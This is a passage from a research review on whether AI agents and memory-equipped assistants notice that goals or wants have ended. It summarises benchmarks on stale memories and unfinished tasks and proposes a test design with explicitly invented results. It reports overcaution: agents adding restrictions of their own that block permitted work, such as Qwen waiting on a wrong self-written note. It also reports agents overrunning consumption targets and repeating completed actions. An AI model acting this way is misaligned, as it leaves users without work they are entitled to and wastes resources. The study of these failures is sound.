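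They also suggest a simpler cause, that the models continue patterns in their own earlier replies. This fits many of the details better than maximising does. A model maximising consumption could have asked for a million units at once, since the supply was unlimited, but GPT-4o mini went up in steps of 5, as if continuing a number sequence. Near the end of the trial in which it passed 200 units above the target, it consumed 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units in successive steps. Maximising wouldn't produce this countdown, nor would trying to correct the level, since that required consuming nothing.

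The crop trials are also evidence against maximising. In one of them, GPT-4o mini settled into harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation while the crop sat at its maximum size, so it could have taken more. In a diminishing-returns trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between an even split and a slight preference for the first total for nearly the whole run. Both patterns look like repetition without runaway growth.

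A model can also push a level past its target just by repeating an action, even if it has no tendency to seek more. Random changes lowered each level by about 1 unit per step on average, so a model that kept consuming 3 units per step would raise the level by about 2. Starting at the target, the level would reach the edge of the tolerated range in about five steps and be about 100 units above the target after 50.

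However, repetition doesn't explain how every failure began. In one trial, GPT-4o mini mostly waited for several steps while the second level fell from 48 to 31 units above its target. It then started consuming 5 units per step, although the level was still far too high and almost all its recent replies for that level had been zeros. Repetition also doesn't explain why the models could manage one target but not two, since they saw their own earlier replies in both tasks. Keeping track of two levels may have been too hard for them.

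Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the models didn't need the history to do well. A useful check would therefore be to run the same tasks with only the rules, the current levels and the latest rewards. If the runaway growth disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause, and if it continued, that would support the maximising explanation. Newer and larger models would also need testing before anyone could conclude that agents in use today have this problem.

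### Tasks left unfinished

An agent that does nothing never overruns, so a test for overrunning should also measure how much work the agent gets done. Goldman and Lang noticed a similar gap in Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, which limits when an agent may drop a goal but doesn't require it to act. A "helper" who waits while you achieve the goal yourself satisfies the definition.

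Agents can also abandon a plan if they lose the record of it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports an experiment with agents playing puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. When agents had a stored record of their commitments, their rate of abandoning goals was 0. Without the record, the rate was 100%, but it could be measured in only two runs.

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence on unfinished work. It uses eight simulated lives, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems for an assistant to notice and resolve, such as an insurer demanding a premium that the user has already paid. Six AI systems went through each life three times. The assistant could read records, contact people, ask for approval and take authorised actions, but had no list of the problems. A problem counted as resolved only when feedback confirmed that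 the assistant had fixed it or kept the user's options open.

The table shows the share of problems each system resolved and the three most common causes among the failures the researchers classified.

| System | Problems resolved | Missing or unconnected information | Available action missed or not adjusted | Restriction the agent added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 61.6% | 46.9% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
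| DeepSeek | 48.3% | 18.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Fable | 36.1% | 46.3% | 10.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen | 35.8% | 24.9% | 12.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemini | 30.7% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 9.3% |
| Grok | 23.6% | 13.7% | 47.7% | 22.3% |

Astra ran in different software from the others, so its lead may not come entirely from the model. Some of the failures also aren't false retirement, since an assistant that never notices the insurer's demand never adopted a goal it could drop. The last two columns are closer to false retirement, and together they account for about 40% of the classified failures. In almost half of all failures, the assistant had obtained all the main facts before the deadline.

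In one case, Gemini found that an inspection and a pickup overlapped. It tried to ask about this on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. It never asked again, although the people it needed were available by day 15, a week before the deadline. Cohen and Levesque's rule would have kept the goal open, since Gemini had no reason to believe that the problem was solved or impossible to solve.

The same study found some false continuation. Across the five systems that shared the same software, the simulation rejected 106 attempts to repeat a completed operation. They occurred in 69 of 2,880 cases (about 2.4%), 59 of which were Gemini's. In one run, Gemini carried out an action on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and then tried to reuse the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13.

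By comparison, restrictions that the assistant added itself caused failures in about 360 of the 2,880 cases, or 12.5%. This suggests that making these agents more cautious would be a poor way to reduce repetition. It doesn't establish that agents in general are more likely to stop too soon than to carry on too long, because the simulation consisted mostly of open problems and gave the assistants fewer chances to repeat finished work. The main score also missed much of the repetition, because 40 of the 69 cases still counted as successes.

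Some of the added restrictions lasted because the assistant wrote them down. On day 19 of one run, Qwen requested a rent review and was rejected on the grounds that its evidence didn't match the procedure. It guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry when that record arrived. On day 24, it was still waiting, although the rejection hadn't mentioned a missing record. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that a task entry works as a commitment only if the software records why it is still active and which event allows the agent to continue, suspend or abandon it. Qwen's note included a reason and an event, but both were wrong.

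Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such notes by giving Qwen3-Max a false one that banned it from contacting anyone about a problem. The model then made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts. Rewording the note without changing its meaning raised this only to 8. When the researchers corrected the note to allow questions but not commitments, the model made the inquiry in all 60. It also made no contact in 360 other tests where the ban was real, so the correction didn't simply make it ignore restrictions.

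## Do assistants with memory notice that a want has ended?

The last section ended with a model that avoided contacting people it was allowed to contact because a false note forbade it. Many assistants now keep notes about their users for months, and a note can become false without anyone telling the assistant. Suppose a user asks for help choosing a kettle in March, the assistant stores "wants to buy a kettle", and the user buys one the next day. If the assistant brings up kettles in June, it is acting on a stale memory, a stored fact about a user that is no longer true.

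Developers recognise a broader problem, over-personalisation, in which an assistant uses personal facts where they don't help. In *PersonaMem-v3*, a project led from Meta, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that an assistant can misuse a true fact about someone by repeating it, stating it too openly or raising it where it doesn't belong. For *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Huawei, examined 100 bad responses from a commercial assistant. In one example they give, a user asks for something to fall asleep to and gets fast tracks because the assistant remembers that the user likes strong rhythms. The user may still like strong rhythms as much as ever, so over-personalisation covers much more than wants that have ended.

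### How an assistant stores and finds facts

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants with memory usually work. The assistant extracts facts from past conversations and saves them. When the user makes a new request, it retrieves the saved facts that seem related and adds them to the text the language model reads before answering.

Some assistants keep the facts in one document, which the model rewrites as it learns more. Others, such as those built on the commercial product Mem0, store many short facts and search them by meaning. An embedding model turns each fact and the request into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system then retrieves the facts whose lists are closest to the request's. It usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists divided by the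 product of their vector lengths, and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the problem. In this example, the first number measures how much a text is about shopping, and the second measures how much it is about making tea.

| Text | Numbers | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Request in June: "What should I buy for the kitchen?" | 3, 1 | |
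| Fact stored in March: "Wants to buy a kettle" | 2, 1 | 0.99 |
| Fact stored in April: "Makes tea in the new kettle every morning" | 1, 3 | 0.60 |

If the system retrieves only the closest fact, the model's input includes the want but not the new kettle. The score doesn't depend on dates or on whether a fact is still true, so "wants to buy a kettle" scores 0.99 both before and after the purchase. A bonus for recent facts would help here, but it would also lower the ranking of old facts that still hold, such as a liking for jazz that the user mentioned two years ago.

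These systems also tend to retrieve something even when nothing fits. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions on topics far from each user's interests. The memory systems still returned a substantial number of facts, most of them only weakly similar to the question. Across the whole test, which also covers flattery and repetitive answers, adding memory lowered the scores of six models by 26.2% to 61.1%. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. The facts retrieved for the off-topic questions were irrelevant rather than out of date, but a system that always retrieves something has many chances to bring up a want that has ended.

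### When a later remark ends an earlier fact

People rarely tell an assistant to cross something off. They mention the new kettle in passing, and the assistant has to work out what follows. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a test of this skill from 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg. They never say that they have stopped cycling. The researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, making histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three kinds of question:

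- **Direct:** Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **Presupposing the old fact:** Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- **Unprompted:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In some scenarios, the later remark replaces the old fact with a new value, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, it changes one thing, which rules out another. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers, with replaced facts before the slash and knock-on effects after it. The last three rows show results for the same model with no memory system, with an existing system called LightMem, and with CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues designed.

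| System | Direct | Presupposing the old fact | Unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
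| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models tested without a memory system. When a new fact had replaced an old one, it nearly always reported the change if asked directly, but it usually accepted the old fact when the question assumed it was still true. For example, it could often work out that a user had moved, yet still plan an evening in the old city if the request assumed the user lived there.

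Part of this fall may be due to deference to the person asking. A question that begins "since the user rides every day" is a recent statement about the user, so an assistant could reasonably give it some weight. Someone who says that a user with a new kettle needs a kettle may know that the new one has broken. The best reply would mention the conflict and ask about it, but nearly all of these systems failed to mention it.

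A fulfilled goal resembles the knock-on scenarios, because buying a kettle changes what the person owns and so ends the want. The test's topics include possessions, long-term goals and reading lists, but it has no category for fulfilled wants, so the second figure in each cell is only a rough guide to how a model would handle one. Some knock-on scenarios are also harder than the kettle example. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, although someone on holiday in Arizona could say the same.

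Every scenario contains a change that ends the old fact, so the test can detect when an assistant keeps relying on a fact that has ended, but not when it discards one that still holds. An assistant that treated everything it remembered as unreliable would lose no points for discarding facts that were still true.

### Finding the new fact isn't enough

When the question was direct, LightMem included the new evidence among the 20 facts it retrieved 77.5% of the time. But it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence first in only 5.2%. Search by meaning should produce this ranking, because a question about cycling to work is closer in meaning to a remark about cycling than to one about a broken leg. The unprompted questions mentioned neither, and for those the old evidence ranked first in 25.5% of cases and the new in 20.2%. Even when LightMem had retrieved the new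 evidence, 78.6% of its answers to unprompted questions still failed.

LightMem could also have fixed the problem earlier, because it looked up the three most closely related stored facts whenever a new remark came in. These included the outdated fact in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those outdated facts as needing a change, so both versions usually stayed in memory.

Xiang and colleagues tested how accurately assistants answer when they retrieve both a preference that a user has changed or reversed and the new one that replaced it. With the memory system Mem0 and the small model Qwen3-8B, 53.1% of answers were right when the system retrieved only the new preference, but 26.4% were right when it retrieved both. The cases in which it retrieved both may have been harder, so the old preference may not account for the whole difference. Accuracy also depended on the model.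 With A-Mem, another memory system, which nearly always retrieved both versions for Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 24.0% for that model and 73.4% for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These users had changed their minds, which differs from getting what they wanted, but an assistant that remembers both "wants a kettle" and "has a new kettle" faces a similar choice.

### Marking memories as out of date

When a new remark arrives, CUPMEM decides whether older memories still hold, rather than waiting until someone asks a question. It files each memory under a type, such as health or possessions. If a user mentioned a new kettle, the system would record it, look for other memories that the news might affect, and have a language model judge each one. The model can keep the memory, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. Later answers use only the active memories as facts about the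 present, and the system warns the model when a question assumes something marked stale.

With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and from those that presupposed the old fact. For unprompted advice, CUPMEM scored only 32% when a new fact had replaced the old one and 43% for knock-on effects, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. A question about the bicycle points the assistant to the stale memory, but when asked for a commute plan, it has to realise that the leg matters. The underlying model may be limiting these scores, since GPT-4o-mini alone scored 11.0% and 1.5% on the same questions. Running CUPMEM with a stronger model would test this.

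The scoring may also be too strict for unprompted advice. Another language model marked the answers by checking for signs that the assistant knew about the change. An assistant that suggested the bus might have taken the broken leg into account without saying so. The model's marks matched people's on 95.8% of the answers they checked, but Chao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some good answers to open-ended questions.

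CUPMEM depends on a list of memory types that its designers wrote in advance, and processing one scenario cost about $0.37, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. For fulfilled goals, the larger uncertainty is how often it would mark a want as stale when the user still has it. A user who mentions a new kettle at the office may still need one at home, and STALE has no such cases.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address this risk by following recorded links between memories instead of similarity of meaning. In their example, an assistant plans a hotel stay and then learns that the hotel is sold out. The system marks the old record of a free room as superseded and adds a weaker warning to the claims and decisions that relied on it. A similar memory that didn't rely on that record stays active. By the same logic, news that the office has a kettle would end the search for an office kettle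 but not the search for a home one.

PACMI also keeps old records instead of deleting them. For questions about the present, it adds 0.12 to the retrieval score of an active memory and subtracts 0.22 from that of a superseded one. For questions about the past, it favours the old records. Someone whose kettle breaks after three years could ask which models they had compared last time, and the assistant would still have the record.

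The test had 100 cases and 300 questions, and PACMI gave more correct answers than the other methods. However, the researchers supplied the links between memories, so the result doesn't show that a system could find them in ordinary conversation. When they stopped the system from following the links, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Wants that expire

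PersonaMem-v3 comes closest to testing wants that end, because some of its users have short-term interests tied to a trip, an event or a purchase. Jiang and colleagues started from more than a million records of social media use over 30 days. To protect privacy, the users in these records are invented, each drawn from the combined histories of about ten similar people. GPT-5.5 then inferred what 200 of these users liked and wrote the rest of their digital records, including messages, chatbot conversations and calendars.

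An inferred interest needed a minimum number of points to pass. Each deliberate action that supported it, such as a like, was worth 1 point, and each indirect sign, such as lingering on a video, was worth half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence came from deliberate actions and 50 if it came from indirect signs. A short-term interest needed only 3 points, since it has less time to build up evidence.

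Two tasks test whether an assistant notices that a short-term interest has expired. In the chat task, the user asks a question after the expiry date, and a language model judges the assistant's answer and records whether the answer relied on the old interest. In the feed task, the assistant ranks posts before and after the expiry date. The table also includes two tasks on repetition. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

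| Model and how it used the history | Expired interest, chat | Expiring interest, feed | Repeated topic, feed | Repeated topic, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading everything | 73.1 | 56.4 | 76.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.5, written summary | 79.7 | 46.2 | 84.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Mem0 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 68.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.5, searching files | 67.9 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, reading everything | 63.7 | 51.3 | 67.3 | 91.7 |
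| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written summary | 67.4 | 44.9 | 78.0 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, searching files | 65.7 | 46.2 | 61.3 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, searching files | 64.6 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 92.5 |

In the chat task, answers based on Mem0 relied on the expired interest 51.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5 with a written summary and between 37% and 40% for file search. Bad answers focused on things like shipping a car or planning a cruise after the user had moved on. The instructions for writing the summary covered useful facts about the user but not when a want ends, so better instructions might reduce the error further.

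The systems rank differently on the feed task. Mem0 was the worst in chat but second best here, while GPT-5.5's written summary was the best in chat but near the bottom here. One possible reason is that the feed score combines using an interest while it lasts with dropping it afterwards. If half the tests came before the expiry date, a system that never noticed expiry could still score 50 by getting all of those right and the rest wrong. The published scores, which range from 44.9 to 60.3, are close to that, and a combined score can't separate false continuation from false retirement.

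Jiang and colleagues say they scored the feed-ranking tasks with NDCG@5, which measures how near the top the right posts are ranked. If only one post is right, the score is 1 when it is ranked first, 0.63 when second, 0.39 when fifth and 0 when lower. A random order of 16 posts would average about 0.18. But each of the eight scores for expiring interests equals a whole number divided by 78, from 35/78 to 47/78, which looks more like the result of 78 tests marked right or wrong than an average of NDCG@5 scores. If so, chance alone could move each score by about 11 percentage points either way, and the order of the systems means little.

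The main limitation for fulfilled goals is that these interests end on a particular date. The underlying records show what people liked, watched and skipped, but not whether they got what they wanted. Someone who stops looking at cruises may have been on one, or may have decided they couldn't afford it. An assistant could do well by dropping every short-term interest after a few weeks, even though a user who still hasn't found a kettle needs help for longer.

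Letting all interests lapse would also be a mistake, because users kept returning to 77% of the 1,554 sustained interests that the researchers traced through the records. Another 13% faded, 8% were growing and about 1% were brief bursts. Written summaries already lose some interests that users still have, by accident. At the standard size, only 83.1% of the facts added along the way were still in the final version, in any wording.

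### Tiring of a topic

The two repetition tasks are about satiation. The assistant makes a series of recommendations, or answers a series of questions, that all invite it to bring up the same interest. It may do so a few times, but should then vary its suggestions or stop mentioning the interest. Scores ranged from 80.5 to 98.2 in chat but only from 59.8 to 84.7 in feeds. An assistant can avoid repetition in chat just by answering the question, while in a feed it has to find something else the user would like.

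In the feed task, written summaries did best for both models tested with them, and the three systems that searched files did worst. An agent that searches the same history for each recommendation may keep finding the same strong evidence, just as a play count keeps favouring the same song.

The tasks measure whether the assistant stays within a limit on repetition, not whether the user is bored. The researchers chose that limit, but the studies of enjoyment in earlier sections found that people tire at very different rates. The tasks also don't check whether the assistant returns to the topic once the user might welcome it again. A user can also be tired of hearing about jazz from an assistant and still enjoy jazz every evening.

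### Setting aside a preference that still holds

An assistant with a perfectly up-to-date memory would still have to decide which facts matter now. Feng and colleagues tested this judgement by giving people and models one remembered preference and a request. When the preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that more capable models do worse, but this holds only among the three larger models, because Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, scored lowest.

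Much newer models have the same difficulty. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. In one situation they can pay for a hand-poured cup, and in the other they have only enough credit for coffee from the urn.

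When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in between 71.0% (GPT-6 Astra) and 92.0% (Grok 4.6) of pairs, excluding answers that hedged by covering both possibilities. The models did better when choosing from four prepared replies. For example, Claude Opus 5 picked the cheap coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

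These preferences were all still true, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can detect that a want has ended. An ended want should be easier to handle in one respect, because the assistant can mark it as finished, whereas it has to keep the preference for hand-poured coffee and judge whether it applies to each request. But if "wants to buy a kettle" is still in memory as a current fact, the results suggest that even these models would often act on it. Neither STALE nor PersonaMem-v3 included Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether those models are better at detecting outdated facts.

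Telling the model to be careful helps somewhat. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that a memory can be true without being applicable, it used the preference in both situations in 54.0% of pairs, down from 71.0%. It answered both situations well in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%. But caution can also suppress memories the user would want the assistant to use. Xiang and colleagues found that reminding DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate lowered its scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the remembered preference should have shaped the answer.

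## How could an AI assistant be tested for this failure?

The memory tests in the last section each leave out part of the problem. STALE doesn't check whether an assistant keeps facts that still hold, and the short-term interests that Jiang and colleagues tested end on a date, not when the user gets what they wanted. A test of fulfilled goals needs to include both goals the user has met and similar goals that are still open. The design proposed below combines parts of existing tests, and all the results given for it are invented.

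### What tests of shopping assistants measure now

The closest existing test, *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers shopping advice. It gave ten language models 169 difficult requests from real commercial conversations, each with the dated conversation and a set of product records. Some needs had expired, such as a gift for a date that had passed. Experts wrote a checklist for each case before the models replied. The researchers also reviewed seven other shopping benchmarks and judged that three partly check whether a user's earlier needs still apply and none checks this fully.

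The two best models met more than 95% of the basic requirements. But when the user had switched to a new shopping task, 24.5% of replies misused a person, requirement or date that the user had mentioned. In cases that depended on whether an earlier need still applied, 11.2% of replies made this error, and 11.3% treated something unknown as settled. Misused details caused only 4.4% of all failures on the basic requirements, so they would barely affect an overall score. The error categories don't distinguish replies that pursued an expired need from replies that ignored a current one. The researchers leave purchase, return and replacement cycles for later work.

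*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested agents that book and buy things. It used 192 situations, each with a plain version and nine variants that changed one thing at a time. In one variant, the agent's memory also held an older preference that conflicted with the user's current one. The user always had an open request, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell if someone still wants a purchase at all. Its paired variants are a good model for a test that does.

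### Histories that differ in one fact

Each case in the proposed test starts with the same conversation, in which a user asks for help choosing a kettle. One later message differs between five versions, while the unrelated messages around it, the dates and the final prompt stay the same.

| State of the want | Message that differs | Should the assistant suggest a kettle? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "I still haven't sorted out a kettle." | Yes |
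| Met and stated | "I bought a kettle on Saturday." | No |
| Met but only implied | "The new kettle is so quick." | No |
| Met but due again | "The kettle I bought in May has stopped working." | Yes |
| Part of a collection | "I bought a kettle on Saturday, the tenth in my collection." | Yes |

A test about detergent can keep the user's message the same and change only its date. A user who said two days ago that they had just bought a month's supply doesn't need more, but one who said so five weeks ago probably does. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant has to consider how much time has passed.

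The final prompt also varies, because the previous section's results suggest that an assistant can pass one kind of question and fail another. The user might make an open request, such as asking what to get for the kitchen, or one that presupposes the old want, such as "Since I still need a kettle, which one would you get?" If the user has already bought a kettle, the best reply to the second kind mentions the new kettle and checks what the user means, so that kind needs its own score.

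On the third kind of occasion, a shop announces a kettle sale, and the assistant can send a message or stay silent. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that silence must be a genuine alternative in such decisions, but instructions can easily rule it out. In an experiment in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), researchers told a shopping agent that the user wanted it to complete the purchase, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. An agent that buys under those instructions may be obeying them rather than misjudging what the user wants. The researchers also ran a version without this delegation. A test of fulfilled goals should use neutral instructions for its main results and report results under any other instructions separately.

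### Finding where the error starts

An assistant can suggest a kettle the user no longer wants because its training rewarded such suggestions, because its memory still lists the kettle as wanted, or because it ignores a correct memory. These faults need different fixes, so the test checks for each one separately.

To test the reward model, a developer scores the same reply, such as "This £30 kettle boils quickly", after each history. A lower score after the purchase is weak evidence on its own, because Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt. The developer therefore also needs to score a second reply about something the user wants in both histories, such as a desk lamp.

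| Reply | Score when the kettle is still wanted | Score after the user buys one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a kettle | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Suggests a desk lamp | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

The kettle's score fell by only 0.2 more than the lamp's. The predicted chance that people would prefer the kettle reply to the lamp reply drops from 62% to 57%, so this reward model still ranks a kettle first for someone who has just bought one. The comparison should also include a reply that suggests nothing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that leading reward models have trouble judging replies by a particular user's preferences, so a failure here would not be surprising. But a reward model mostly shapes an assistant during training, so a poor result on this test can explain a general tendency but not one particular reply.

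To test memory, the developer reads the stored notes after the message that differs and checks whether they mark the want as met. The test should also log which notes reach the language model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for sensitive facts in *HUSH-Bench*, using the same harmless requests with and without a history containing one marked disclosure. Three memory systems passed the marked disclosure to the language model in only 23.0% to 30.3% of cases, but three of the four models still drew heavily on the user's past because related notes and summaries remained available. Marking "wants to buy a kettle" as met may similarly have little effect if the memory also contains "comparing kettles under £40".

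The last thing to test is whether the assistant acts correctly on an accurate note. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes memory notes for a separate agent, using short histories that differed in one message. In ten of these histories, the user had withdrawn a preference. The notes recorded the withdrawal every time, but one agent respected it in 1 of the ten cases and another in 2. When the user had replaced the old preference with a new one, both agents were right in 9 of ten cases. Agents in the company-purchasing experiment similarly repeated steps that an accurate checklist showed as done.

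There were only ten cases of each kind, but the contrast suggests that agents follow a note about what is true now more reliably than a note about what to avoid. If so, "has a new kettle" would work better than "no longer wants a kettle". The proposed test could check this by swapping one note for the other.

Giving the assistant a correct note also helps show where its errors come from. If it wrongly suggests a kettle in 46 of 100 cases when it relies on its own memory but in only 12 when given a correct note, better memory could prevent about 34 of the errors. The other 12 come from how the assistant uses what it reads.

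### Removing general drift

Any extra message can change a reply. For example, a user who mentions a purchase may seem to have less money left, so the assistant might suggest fewer products of every kind. The desk lamp also controls for this, because the user still wants one in both histories.

| Suggestion | Suggested while the kettle is wanted | Suggested after the user buys one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
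| Kettle | 80% | 30% | −50 points |
| Desk lamp | 70% | 55% | −15 points |
| Difference | | | −35 points |

After the purchase, the assistant's rate of suggesting a kettle falls by 50 points and its rate of suggesting a lamp falls by 15, which leaves 35 points for noticing that the user no longer needs a kettle. This subtraction assumes that the general effect would lower both rates by the same number of points. That can't hold if the assistant rarely suggests lamps, since a rate of 5% can't fall by 15 points. The control also has to be unrelated to the want. A teapot would be a poor choice, because someone with a new kettle may want a teapot more than before.

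A second control replaces the message about buying the kettle with a neutral one, such as "I cleaned the oven on Saturday." *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing a meaningful edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, then testing the difference statistically. In a related check by Liu, the user either added a requirement partway through the task or sent a message of the same form that only restated the existing requirement.

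The size of the effect matters as well as its statistical significance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) accepts a claim that a prompt edit changes a model's behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and rejects it if the rate moves by 15 or less. The 35-point change in the kettle example would fall in between. These cut-offs are useful for separating clear effects from clear non-effects, but an assistant with a 35-point change still makes many unwanted suggestions.

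### Counting both errors

The false-continuation rate is the share of met wants that the assistant still acts on. The false-retirement rate is the share of live wants, including those that are due again or part of a collection, that it fails to act on. An assistant that never suggests anything has a false-continuation rate of 0% and a false-retirement rate of 100%. For an assistant that always makes a suggestion, the rates are reversed. A test needs to measure both rates, because either one alone would give a perfect score to one of these strategies.

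The next table gives invented results for two assistants that each received the open request after 100 histories of each kind. Each cell shows the number of errors, followed by a 95% interval for the error rate.

| State of the want | What counts as an error | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Not suggesting | 8 (4–15%) | 30 (22–40%) |
| Met and stated | Suggesting | 10 (6–17%) | 2 (1–7%) |
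| Met but only implied | Suggesting | 46 (37–56%) | 8 (4–15%) |
| Met but due again | Not suggesting | 20 (13–29%) | 65 (55–74%) |
| Part of a collection | Not suggesting | 22 (15–31%) | 75 (66–82%) |

Assistant A made 56 errors on the 200 met wants, a false-continuation rate of 28%, and 50 errors on the 300 live wants, a false-retirement rate of 17%. Assistant B's rates are 5% and 57%. If the test had included only met wants, B would have looked far better than A. The other rows show that B has mostly learned to drop a product once the user mentions having it.

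Adding the two rates gives a quick check against gaming. The sum is 100% for an assistant that always suggests the item, never suggests it, or decides at random. It is 45% for A and 62% for B, so both use some information about the want, and A uses more.

The intervals treat the 100 cases in each row as independent. This is reasonable within a row if the cases involve different wants, but not across rows, because the same want appears in all five versions. An interval for an overall rate should come from repeatedly resampling wants, keeping all versions of each want together, as Liu did with booking situations. Comparisons between assistants should also pair their results on each case.

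### When is a suggestion worth making?

Which assistant is better depends on how much each error costs. Let p be the chance that the user needs the item, b the benefit of a wanted suggestion and c the cost of an unwanted one. Staying silent has a value of 0, and a suggestion has an expected value of

pb − (1 − p)c

By the threshold rule from the first section, the assistant should make the suggestion only if

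p > c / (b + c)

If a wanted suggestion has a benefit b of 10 and an unwanted one does harm c of 1, the assistant should suggest an item only when the chance that the user needs it is above 1/11, or about 9%. With a 3% chance that the user needs a second kettle, suggesting one has an expected value of −0.67. With a 40% chance that they need detergent, a reminder has an expected value of 3.4. The assistant should therefore mention the detergent but not the kettle.

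At these costs, assistant A's errors in the table add up to 556 and assistant B's to 1,710, so A is much better. If the assistant places orders itself and a mistaken order costs 30, the totals are 2,180 for A and 2,000 for B, so B's caution makes it slightly better. These totals assume that the five kinds of case are equally common. A developer should instead weight each kind by how often it occurs with real users.

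Researchers have weighed help against interruption for decades. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) traces this approach to a 1999 paper by Horvitz and describes a shop assistant that chooses among five responses, including holding back. The agent in *PRISM* (2026) estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that they would accept it. It speaks only if the probability of acceptance exceeds a threshold that depends on the probability of need and on the relative harm of false alarms and misses. Estimating acceptance separately is useful because someone may need detergent but not want a message about it during a funeral.

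The rule requires a good estimate of p. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), a language model gives each item a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a grocery shopper is to buy it again in their next order, based on evidence such as how often and how recently they bought it. Such a score can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that shoppers rebuy about 40% of the items scored 0.4. With a threshold of 9%, small errors near zero matter a lot. A second kettle scored 0.10 would pass even if the true chance of purchase were 3%. Simpler methods may be accurate enough, so a developer should compare a language model with statistical baselines, as *Is More Context Always Better?* (2026) does for predicting the time between purchases.

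As with adverts to recent buyers, the benefit b should count only what the suggestion adds. If the user would have remembered the detergent anyway four times in five, a reminder that seemed to be worth 10 is worth only 2. The threshold then rises from 9% to 33%. The 40% chance of needing detergent is still above the threshold, but by much less. *Proactive Service Agents* calls for more research on how much suggestions add compared with staying silent, and notes that most existing evidence comes from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations.

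### When should the assistant ask?

An assistant can also ask whether the user still needs the item. Suppose asking lowers the value of the outcome by a and always gets a correct answer. The assistant then acts only when the user says yes, so asking has an expected value of pb − a. Asking is better than silence if a is less than pb, and better than acting without asking if a is less than (1 − p)c.

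When the action is only a suggestion, asking rarely helps. "Do you need a kettle?" interrupts the user about as much as suggesting one does, so a is close to c and the second condition fails. Asking is much more useful when the assistant can place orders. With b at 10, c at 30 and a at 1, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 10% and about 97%. It should do nothing below that range and place the order above it.

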